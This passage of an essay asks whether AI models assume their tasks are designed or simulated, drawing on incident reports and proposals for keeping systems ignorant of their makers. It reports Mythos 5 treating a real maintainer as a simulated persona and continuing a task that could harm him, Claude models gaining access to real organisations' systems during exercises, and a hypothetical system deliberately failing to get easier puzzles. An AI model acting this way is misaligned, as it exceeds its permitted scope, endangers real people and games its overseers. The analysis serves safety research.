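The finding that every invalid argument supported the same conclusion has a weakness. The maintainer was real, so every argument for a simulation led to a false conclusion, and investigators who know the right answer may notice flaws in arguments against it more quickly than flaws in arguments for it. It would be useful to repeat the exercise with a maintainer the organisers had invented and see whether the invalid arguments then supported the opposite conclusion.

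Two further results don't depend on that list. First, Järviniemi and colleagues added up to 16 clarifications to the summary, each suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real outsider. After about four, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that continuing would harm a real person and was outside the scope of its task. But when the investigators let it carry on without asking, it continued in every sample, even with all 16 clarifications. The runs were simulated, so they harmed nobody. What Mythos 5 concluded about the maintainer does not seem to have controlled what it did.

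In the second experiment, the investigators interrupted 25 runs after every step to ask whether the maintainer was real. The longer Mythos 5 worked, the more often it answered that the maintainer was simulated. Another model, which read only the tool outputs from those runs, judged that the new evidence counted against a connection with the exercise in 18 runs and for a connection in one. A learner who followed the odds rule would have become less inclined to think the maintainer was simulated.

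However, models do not make this mistake consistently. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 varied scenarios in which every online service was simulated. Most of the models considered the possibility of a simulation in a majority of runs. But all except one then stated more often that the services were real than that they were simulated, so the models' usual mistake here was to miss a simulation that existed.

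The exception was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which stated in 89% of runs that the results from its tools were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, did so in 24%, and the rest in fewer than 10%. Astra was correct in these runs, but they don't show whether it is better at noticing fakes or just quicker to suspect them. Testing that would require knowing how often it says the same thing when its tool results are real. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's report of simulation awareness in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic. That is too often to ignore, but it does not look like a general assumption that tasks are simulated.

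### When developers tell the model it is in a simulation

Mythos 5 had been involved in a similar incident elsewhere. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, which Anthropic published at the end of July 2026, covers three cases in which Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems during exercises. Anthropic had told the models in the prompt that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the internet was open because of a misunderstanding with the partner that had built the exercises.

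The developers of these models had given them the idea of a simulation, and the models had to work out that the developers were mistaken. Like children who have heard from adults that God made the mountains, the models gave answers that reveal very little about what they would have inferred alone.

Three models interpreted the same statement differently. Mythos 5 noted early on that its plan would not be acceptable on the real internet. It then decided that it must be in a simulation, partly because the date was 2026 and partly because it did not recognise the genuine organisations that vouched for the identity of the websites it reached. When automated scanners on the real internet responded to what it had done, Mythos 5 mistook them for scripted characters.

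An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and concluded that it was looking at a complete replica. Later it noticed that a machine it had reached belonged to an account unconnected to the exercise, decided that the target was real, and stopped.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the company it was targeting was real. But the company had the same name as the exercise's fictional target, and the model could reach it from the exercise, so it wrongly assumed that the organisers had meant to include it.

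In July, Anthropic thought the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that what they encountered was simulated. By September, it had changed its mind and described Mythos 5's reasoning as biased. When its researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on what the model had written.

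Part of the evidence for bias came from showing fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the incident separately. The copies were much more likely than the original to read the output as a sign of a real system. The comparison is a little unfair to the original, because the copies lacked the earlier context, including Anthropic's assurance that everything was simulated. Even a perfectly fair reader given that assurance would have started with a different estimate of how likely the system was to be real. The original's failure to change course as the evidence mounted is harder to excuse.

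### A default, a prior, an instruction or a convenient belief

At least four things could lead models to infer that someone has staged their situation. They may presume design by default, as Kelemen thinks people do. They may have learned, reasonably, that situations like theirs are usually tests. They may be repeating what somebody told them. Or their reasoning may be biased towards whatever conclusion lets them finish the task.

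The idea that models presume staging by default has the least support. A model that did so should mention it in ordinary conversations, but GPT-5.2 mentioned an alignment test in only about two of every 10,000. Such a model should also easily notice that a visibly artificial kitchen is artificial or that simulated websites are simulated, but the models mostly either did not remark on these things or got them wrong. The high rates under an empty system prompt are the best evidence for a default, but those models were in an experiment and had reason to think so. Models may still presume staging without saying so, since they seldom mention even what a probe can find.

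A prior learned from experience explains more. Developers and researchers test models constantly, so an exam-style question with no sign of who is asking or why is much more likely to come from a test than from someone's ordinary work. Such a prior would account for the mistakes about homework, the suspicion of high-stakes situations and the effect of a researcher's prose style. The base version of Olmo shows that a model can also acquire this prior from text about tests, without having been tested itself.

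But a sensible prior about exercises does not extend to every person a model meets during one. Mythos 5 was right that the Institute had designed its task. However, it found the maintainer by searching a public website with a very large number of users, and the organisers could have invented at most a few of them. The prior odds that the maintainer was invented were therefore tiny, and the clues Mythos 5 cited barely raised them. A prior also cannot explain why the model's answers increasingly favoured simulation as contrary evidence came in.

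Instructions clearly mattered in the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July. They can't explain the Institute's case in the same way, because the Institute's system prompt described a competition but did not say that the surroundings were simulated. However, Mythos 5 may have told itself that they were. A long task produces more text than a model can process at once, so the model periodically replaces the record with a summary. Mythos 5's summary called the people it had found "personas", so from then on it would have read its earlier guess as an established fact. This probably made things worse, but Mythos 5 continued even in experiments where the investigators had first removed such words.

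The remaining explanation, which the Institute favours, is that the model's reasoning was biased towards finishing the task. This fits the direction of the invalid arguments, their increase as the work went on, and the difference between what Mythos 5 answered when questioned and what it did when left alone. Lack of ability is an unlikely alternative, since Mythos 5 produced more invalid arguments than less capable Anthropic models. Järviniemi and colleagues think the model was probably drawn towards completing assigned tasks rather than towards some goal of its own, but they describe this as difficult to analyse.

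It is less clear where such a habit would come from. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have rewarded models for reaching conclusions that were useful to act on, true or not, though they concede that their evidence is indirect. Anthropic, which can see the training data, looked for a cause and found no single one. It found biased reasoning in records from training, but the rate did not rise as training went on, which is some evidence against the idea that the rewards directly encouraged it.

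Motivated reasoning also doesn't explain ordinary cases, such as GPT-5.2 labeling a homework question as a test, because the model gains nothing by doing so. The prior seems to be the better explanation there, while the Institute's reading seems better for the case of Mythos 5 and the maintainer. If so, the maintainer case is weaker evidence of how readily models infer designers than it first appears. Mythos 5 may have settled on a designer because that conclusion allowed it to continue, and a different obstacle might have led it to a different belief.

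### What these models had already read

All of this concerns tests and simulations, and doesn't show whether language models share the human preference for explaining rocks and rivers by a purpose. Kelemen's questions would be easy to put to a model, but the answers would be hard to interpret because the questions have been in print since 1999, along with an account of which answers science rejects. A proper test would need new questions, as well as false physical explanations that people find as tempting as the false purposes, for the same reason that the experiments on hurried adults need them. Comparing a model's immediate answers with those it gives after long reasoning could then serve as a rough substitute for time pressure.

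If language models had a strong bias toward explanations that involve a purpose, their training data would be an obvious source. People often write about purposes, and the human writing that models learn from includes exams, benchmark questions, rules for capture-the-flag competitions, research papers on whether AI systems notice tests, and stories about characters who discover that their world is a simulation. A model that calls a task a test has already learned the idea of a tester and only has to determine whether it applies to the task.

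Language models start with even more relevant knowledge than the puzzle-solver that already understood agents, because they have learned from detailed descriptions of AI developers and what those developers tend to want. Their record therefore cannot show what a system without that information would infer, whether their false alarms are frequent or rare. Writing about people testing machines might make false alarms more frequent, while the far larger number of ordinary requests that people have written down might make them rarer.

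## Whether a restricted system would share the default, and what ignorance would require

A restricted system is trained without information about humans or itself, so its training data would include none of this. The two AI safety proposals that rely on such ignorance require different amounts of it.

### What developers hope to gain

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant imagine engineers who use an AI system to design a city's mass transit network. The engineers first run it on invented data, and the designs look good. If the system knows about transit but not about people, looking good is decent evidence that the designs are good, because the system could not have aimed at the engineers' approval. If it also knows what engineers approve of, it may have found a bad design that looks good. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this system to a student who studies past tests instead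 of the material, and whose score reflects test-taking skill more than knowledge of the subject.

Knowledge of people could also make bugs more dangerous. Suppose developers make a mistake in a system meant for one bounded task, and it ends up pursuing some objective without limit. Kumar and Garrabrant would rather that objective be abstract, like solving puzzles, than close to human preferences, where an error as small as a reversed sign could be disastrous. A system that can predict which loopholes people overlook is also better able to exploit them.

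The STEM AI proposal is stricter. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would also use transparency tools, which show what a network is computing, to check that it reasons about nothing else. The aim is a powerful problem solver with too little information about people to trick them. However, such a model could not help align other AI systems with human wishes, because that work involves reasoning about humans. Even if the model reasoned only about its assigned problems, it might solve one by building a second model that reasons about other things.

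If a model inferred that something had designed its problems, this would undermine STEM AI more than it would undermine Kumar and Garrabrant's argument. STEM AI bars the model from thinking about anything outside its sandbox, so even wondering about who set the problems breaks the rule. But a system that had concluded only that something chose its puzzles would still know nothing about what engineers approve of, and people could still check its work independently. Those checks would become less independent once the system worked out which answers the chooser accepts.

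Keeping the system ignorant also makes it harder to supervise. If people read its reasoning and correct whatever they dislike, the corrections teach the system what people dislike.

### Where people might get the default

People's readiness to see purposes and makers could come from early attention to agents, growing up among artifacts, what adults say, language, or a drive to explain things. A restricted system would have each of these to a different degree.

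Infants probably have early detectors for agents. *Human's Intuitive Mental Models as a Source of Realistic Artificial Intelligence* lists eyes, motion that starts from rest and the movement of living bodies as likely cues. A system that only proves theorems encounters none of these cues. Games are riskier because predicting an opponent is practice in predicting agents. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess from the rules alone by playing against itself, but it always faced an opponent trying to win. Developers who want an ignorant system would do better to avoid games with two sides.

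In one way the system's world would be more artificial than any child's, since people chose every problem in it. But a child watches people make and use things. On Kelemen's account, children take a goal to be the cause of an object only after learning how people make objects. The system would encounter only artifacts, with no natural things to compare them with, and would never see anyone make one.

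Testimony should be the easiest source to remove, but it appears in unexpected places. The files of mathlib, the main library of formal mathematics for the proof language Lean, open with a copyright notice and their authors' names. Developers could delete those lines, but ordinary computer programs would be harder to clean up because almost every function's name indicates what somebody wanted it for.

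Ordinary language has phrases for talking about purpose, such as "so that" and "what is it for?", and children hear them constantly. A formal notation has no such phrases, but "prove that" is still an instruction from someone.

The drive to explain is the hardest of the five to compare. Children ask why without any reward for the answer. Developers train a network to reduce its errors or raise its score, and an explanation helps only if it does one of those things, as it sometimes will. For example, an exercise at the end of a textbook chapter usually needs the method from that chapter, and a system that picks up this regularity will solve more exercises. It has then learned something about how authors behave, but only as a rule about exercises that doesn't mention an author. Whether many such rules would ever merge into the idea of one author depends on whether that idea is shorter to describe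 than the rules.

A system limited to formal mathematics therefore has very little of what might produce the human default. Exposure to opponents, prose or human-written code would restore some of it.

### Networks that took the infants' tests

Machine learning might still lead a system to infer goals and designers in its own way. The nearest evidence covers only goals and comes from neural networks tested on versions of psychologists' infant experiments. *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) turns several of these experiments, including the one with the jumping circle, into videos of simple shapes moving around a grid. A network is given eight videos of an agent's behaviour and then two possible endings, only one of which fits that behaviour. Its largest error in predicting an ending counts as its surprise. It passes if its surprise is greater for the ending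 that doesn't fit, which would happen half the time by chance.

The networks first trained on 80% of a set of 28,000 practice episodes, each with nine videos. Infants in the laboratory see only the eight videos, although they have already spent most of a year watching people.

The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each network passed. The first column covers the three networks that Gandhi and colleagues tested. The second covers a video transformer from Hein and Diepold's *Comparing Intuitions about Agents' Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants*. The third covers IRENE, a network that *Neural Reasoning about Agents' Goals, Preferences, and Actions* (Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling, 2024) introduced and compared with the others.

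| What the observer should expect | Three early networks | Video transformer | IRENE |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent wants a particular object, not a particular place | 26.3 to 48.3% | 80.8% | 48.5% |
| One agent's preference doesn't carry over to another agent | 48.2 to 50.3% | 49.2% | 74.9% |
| The agent may settle for another object if the first is out of reach | 74.0 to 81.6% | 85.5% | 85.8% |
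| The agent takes an efficient path | 92.8 to 99.2% | 97.5% | 98.1% |
| Only an agent that has been efficient so far must stay efficient | 50.1 to 73.8% | 34.1% | 85.7% |
| The agent ignores a key if the barrier it opens blocks nothing | 55.2 to 78.2% | 91.9% | 52.4% |
| The agent fetches the key only if the barrier is in the way | 47.1 to 62.9% | 64.2% | 83.5% |

All the networks learned to expect efficient paths, and the early ones learned little else. The two early networks that processed the videos in sequence predicted about 70% of the time that the agent would go to the nearer object, regardless of which object it had preferred before. They resemble the learner that sceptics about infants have in mind, which expects short paths and has no other concept of a goal. The newer networks do better, but only on some tasks. IRENE can tell which agent has which preference, yet it does no better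 than chance at telling that an agent prefers an object. This is strange, and it suggests that the network learned several separate regularities.

IRENE also had help, since its input came from files that describe each scene and label the agent as an agent, which an infant has to work out. The Bayesian models that compete with such networks start with even more. The model in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022) has agents, preferences and degrees of efficiency built in. On a similar benchmark, *AGENT* (2021), a planner with built-in physics handled new situations better than a network did. So far, building the concept of a goal into a machine has been a more dependable way to get it to reason about goals than having it learn the concept.

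Infants did not perform flawlessly either. In *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines* (2023), Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues showed the videos to 11-month-olds over Zoom. In the larger of two experiments, 58 infants looked reliably longer at the unexpected ending in only two of the six tasks, those about wanting an object (p = .049) and taking an efficient path (p = .008).

Stojnić and colleagues also measured how far each early network's pattern of surprise was from the infants'. The errors ranged from 0.297 to 0.492, whereas an imaginary observer that is never surprised had an error of only 0.143. This gap is weaker evidence against the networks than it seems, because the infants' own preferences were weak and an indifferent observer was bound to resemble them. The networks' errors were also larger because inefficient paths surprised them more than they surprised the infants.

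It is unclear whether the early networks expected an agent that had been inefficient to become efficient. Gandhi and colleagues concluded that the networks made this mistake, while Stojnić and colleagues, who included several of the same researchers, concluded that they did not. The two tests made different comparisons, so each conclusion may be right for its own test.

These are small networks, and none of them had human text to learn from. *BabyReasoningBench* (2026) tested two small language models that were trained on childlike text, using developmental tasks put into words. They scored well below the maximum and were unreliable about what other people believe, though most of the tasks are trivial for the largest current models. The largest models have more of everything, including human writing, so we can't tell from this comparison whether a restricted system, which would have the size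 without the writing, would have the same ability.

### How little data a good reasoner needs

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in 2008 that size, or at least intelligence, would be enough. In his story *That Alien Message*, a world of unusually clever people sees stars change brightness in a sequence that encodes pictures, which arrive years apart. From a handful of pictures, they work out much about the physics of a universe outside their own and realise that they are living in a simulation. In his view, people underestimate how much information data contains because they use it poorly. He suggests that an ideal reasoner with a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple.

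A set of mathematical problems does contain clues of this kind. If the problems use decimal notation, the number ten recurs for no mathematical reason. If they are ordered by difficulty, the order reflects what people find hard, which often isn't what takes a computer longest. A very capable system could notice that such choices are arbitrary and look for an explanation outside mathematics.

But the people in the story already know about minds, messages and computers. They recognise the blinking stars as a message because they have sent messages themselves. The story is about how far such people could get on little data, and it assumes they have the concept that a restricted system might lack. If a plain rule predicts the problems as well as the hypothesis of a designer does, greater intelligence gives no reason to prefer the designer.

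Relying on that would still be unwise. A plain rule works only as well as the developers can hide their own habits, and a cleverer system could detect smaller habits. The benchmark results suggest that present networks don't infer agents on their own when a shortcut is enough, but they are weak evidence about a system able to do original science.

### Three ways of not knowing

"Ignorant of its makers" could describe three different systems. One has no concept of a designer. Another has the concept, perhaps from playing against opponents, but doesn't believe it applies to its own tasks. The last believes that somebody set its tasks but doesn't know why. How long each kind of ignorance would last depends on whether the system infers a designer easily and by default, or only after much work.

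| | If it is a cheap default | If it is a hard-won discovery |
|---|---|---|
| No concept of a designer | Ends early, perhaps as soon as the system has to predict anything that pursues goals | Can last through most of training, or for good if plain rules predict well enough |
| Has the concept but doesn't apply it | Ends with the first suggestive cue | Lasts until the evidence builds up, so developers have some time |
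| Believes in a designer but doesn't know the purpose | The usual condition, and the system fills the gap with a guess | Arrives late, and the system already knows some of the designer's habits |

The bottom row implies that a learner that infers a designer from evidence will know something about the designer's habits by the time it is convinced, because it infers the designer when those habits improve its predictions. A learner that presumes a designer is just as confident but knows almost nothing about the designer, so it has to supply the designer's aims from somewhere else. Belief inferred from evidence is therefore safer, because it comes later and is better informed.

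The distinction also determines how thoroughly developers have to hide the evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the training data contain 10,000 independent hints of a designer, each of which doubles the odds, and that a filter removes 99.9% of them. The remaining ten multiply the odds by 1,024. A learner that started at about one in a million, because it had to build the idea from nothing, ends at about one in a thousand, so the filter has worked. But the same filter fails for a learner that already understood agents and started at 1 to 32, because that learner ends at 32 to 1 in favour of a designer.

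### Keeping the evidence out

Developers have experience withholding knowledge from language models, though mostly knowledge about weapons. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after filtering out text related to biological threats. They then trained the models on such text to test whether the ignorance would last. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words), more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Filtering did not worsen performance on unrelated subjects.

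Filtering is promising for removing a topic such as biological weapons, which has its own vocabulary and papers that a filter can recognise. Human authorship is harder to remove because all human text has it. A filter that deleted every sentence mentioning people would still leave many theorems that people chose because they found them interesting.

O'Brien and colleagues also found that the filtered models could use the missing knowledge once it was supplied, for instance through a search tool. An ignorant system would have the same weakness, so a single job description that begins "our customer needs" could undo years of careful filtering.

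Developers also can't easily predict which data matter. When Bortoletto and colleagues left out some of IRENE's training tasks, they found that training on one kind of task did not always help with similar tests, and that training on an unrelated kind sometimes did. If the same holds at a larger scale, developers who remove all the data that look relevant to agents may still leave in data that teach a network about agents.

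Unlearning, which means training a finished model to lose some of its knowledge, looks weaker than filtering. Deeb and Roger (2024) took models that had supposedly unlearned a set of facts and retrained them on some of those facts, chosen so that knowing them would not help anyone guess the rest. The models still recovered 88% of their original accuracy on the other facts, so most of the knowledge had evidently stayed in the model and was just harder to reach. If a system has already learned about its makers, unlearning would hide that belief, and later training might bring it back.

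Models can also infer a fact that is not stated in their training data. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, trained language models only on the distances between known cities and a city identified by a code. The models could then identify the city as Paris without reasoning step by step or seeing the distances again. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and for complicated facts.

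These models already knew about Paris, however, and only had to connect the hints to it. The experiment is some evidence that scattered hints could lead a system to start applying a concept of a designer that it already has. It is much weaker evidence that a system without the concept would invent it.

STEM AI also depends on developers noticing if the system stops being ignorant of people, which would be hard with the transparency tools. The probe for test awareness was built from paired prompts that told a model who was talking to it, and developers can't write such prompts for a system that has no concept of people. They would have to look for the concept of a designer without an example of it, or teach the concept to a copy of the system and hope that the original would represent it the same way.

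### A false account or a true one

If the system is kept only partly ignorant, it will believe in a designer whose aims it has to guess, and a wrong guess could do more harm than either full knowledge or none. For example, suppose the puzzle-solving program is sure that a trainer sets its puzzles, when a customer does. It notices that it gets similar puzzles after a mistake, and that it now finds them easy. If easy puzzles raise its score, it might start making mistakes on purpose. This would waste some time if a trainer were setting the puzzles, but the customer would receive wrong answers to real questions.

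A system that is confident about purposes can also use that confidence to excuse harm, as when Mythos 5 decided that the organisers of its exercise must have planted a stranger there for it to use. A system might also mistake its own bugs for instructions.

The obvious alternative is to tell the system the truth, which would weaken the restriction less than it seems to. Kumar and Garrabrant mainly want to keep a system from knowing what people approve of and how to influence them. A short statement that people built the system, want correct answers to these problems and may have made mistakes in building it reveals very little of that. It does tell the system that people exist and can be wrong, which is a first step towards modelling them, and STEM AI's stricter rule would exclude even that.

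A true statement helps only if the system can understand it and has reason to believe it. A theorem prover without language can neither understand nor believe such a statement. Its developers could at most train the corresponding behaviour, for example by rewarding it for stopping when a problem looks unlike any it has seen. Language models can understand the statement but may not trust it. Anthropic told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but was wrong. A model that discovers its developers have made one false statement about its situation has reason to doubt the next.

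Ignorance seems better for a small system that works only on formal problems. It has no downside there, and the system can hardly form a false theory of its makers without the idea of a maker. For a system that reads prose or works for customers, telling it the truth seems better, because it will arrive at some account of its makers anyway. The worst case is a system capable enough to infer a designer but too poorly informed to get the designer's purposes right, and a powerful STEM AI could easily be such a system. Kumar and Garrabrant reach a compatible conclusion about human models in general, that developers should either build them very well or not at all, and should decide early.

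### A test with undesigned worlds

An experiment could find out whether a learner without human data presumes a designer. It would need some environments that somebody designed and, to reveal false alarms, some that nobody did. Each learner would be a newly trained network that has seen no human text, and its job would be to solve or predict a long series of items. Four environments would be enough:

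- A setter chooses puzzles for the learner and goes back to easier ones when it fails.
- The learner gets the same puzzles in the same order as another learner did, from a recording, so its own failures change nothing.
- The learner predicts natural records, such as rainfall or radioactive decay, which the experimenters pick from archives by lottery so that their choices shape the series as little as possible.
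- The learner predicts natural records that happen to look planned, such as tides. These play the part of the pointy rock.

Experimenters can't ask such a learner what it believes, but they can use the infant method, which doesn't require questions. After training, they would present a kind of failure the learner has never had and then two continuations, one in which the next items become easier and one in which the series does not change in response. A learner that has memorised a separate rule for each old kind of failure has no reason to expect help with a new one, but a learner that represents a helper does, so the unhelpful continuation should surprise it more. If it also expects the rain to become easier to predict after a mistake, that expectation is a false alarm.

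A learner that expects help can be wrong about whether there is a designer, or about what the designer is doing. The recorded puzzles do have a designer, who chose them for somebody else, so a learner that expects help there makes only the second error. The natural records have no designer, so a learner that expects help from one there makes the first.

Half of the learners should first practise predicting things that pursue goals, and the other half things that only roll and bounce. The experimenters should also vary how much computation each learner may use before it responds, as a stand-in for time pressure. If assuming a designer is a default that takes little computation, both groups will expect help after a few puzzles, even from the rain, and more so when computation is short. If the idea of a designer is instead difficult to discover, learners will need many puzzles before they expect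 help and will seldom expect it in the natural records. A split result seems most likely, in which only the learners that practised on goal-pursuing things expect help early and sometimes expect it where there is none. That would mean the default comes from the training data rather than from learning itself, and developers would know what to filter.

The experimenters would need about 75 separately trained networks in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a false-alarm rate of 5% from one of 20%. Training that many is feasible if the networks are as small as the ones that took the infant tests. But using such small networks is the plan's main weakness, since Yudkowsky's argument is about far more capable reasoners. The experimenters could repeat the test at several sizes and see how quickly the number of puzzles needed falls. If each tenfold increase in size halved that number,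 systems could remain ignorant through a good deal of progress. If larger networks needed only a handful of puzzles and raised few false alarms about the rain, the discovery would be easy for them even though it was never a default, and filtering would have to be almost perfect to delay it.

The test would miss a learner that believes in a setter who doesn't care whether it fails. To detect such a learner, the experimenters would have to give the setter some other habit, such as favoring symmetrical puzzles, and check whether the learner expects that habit to carry over to a new kind of puzzle.
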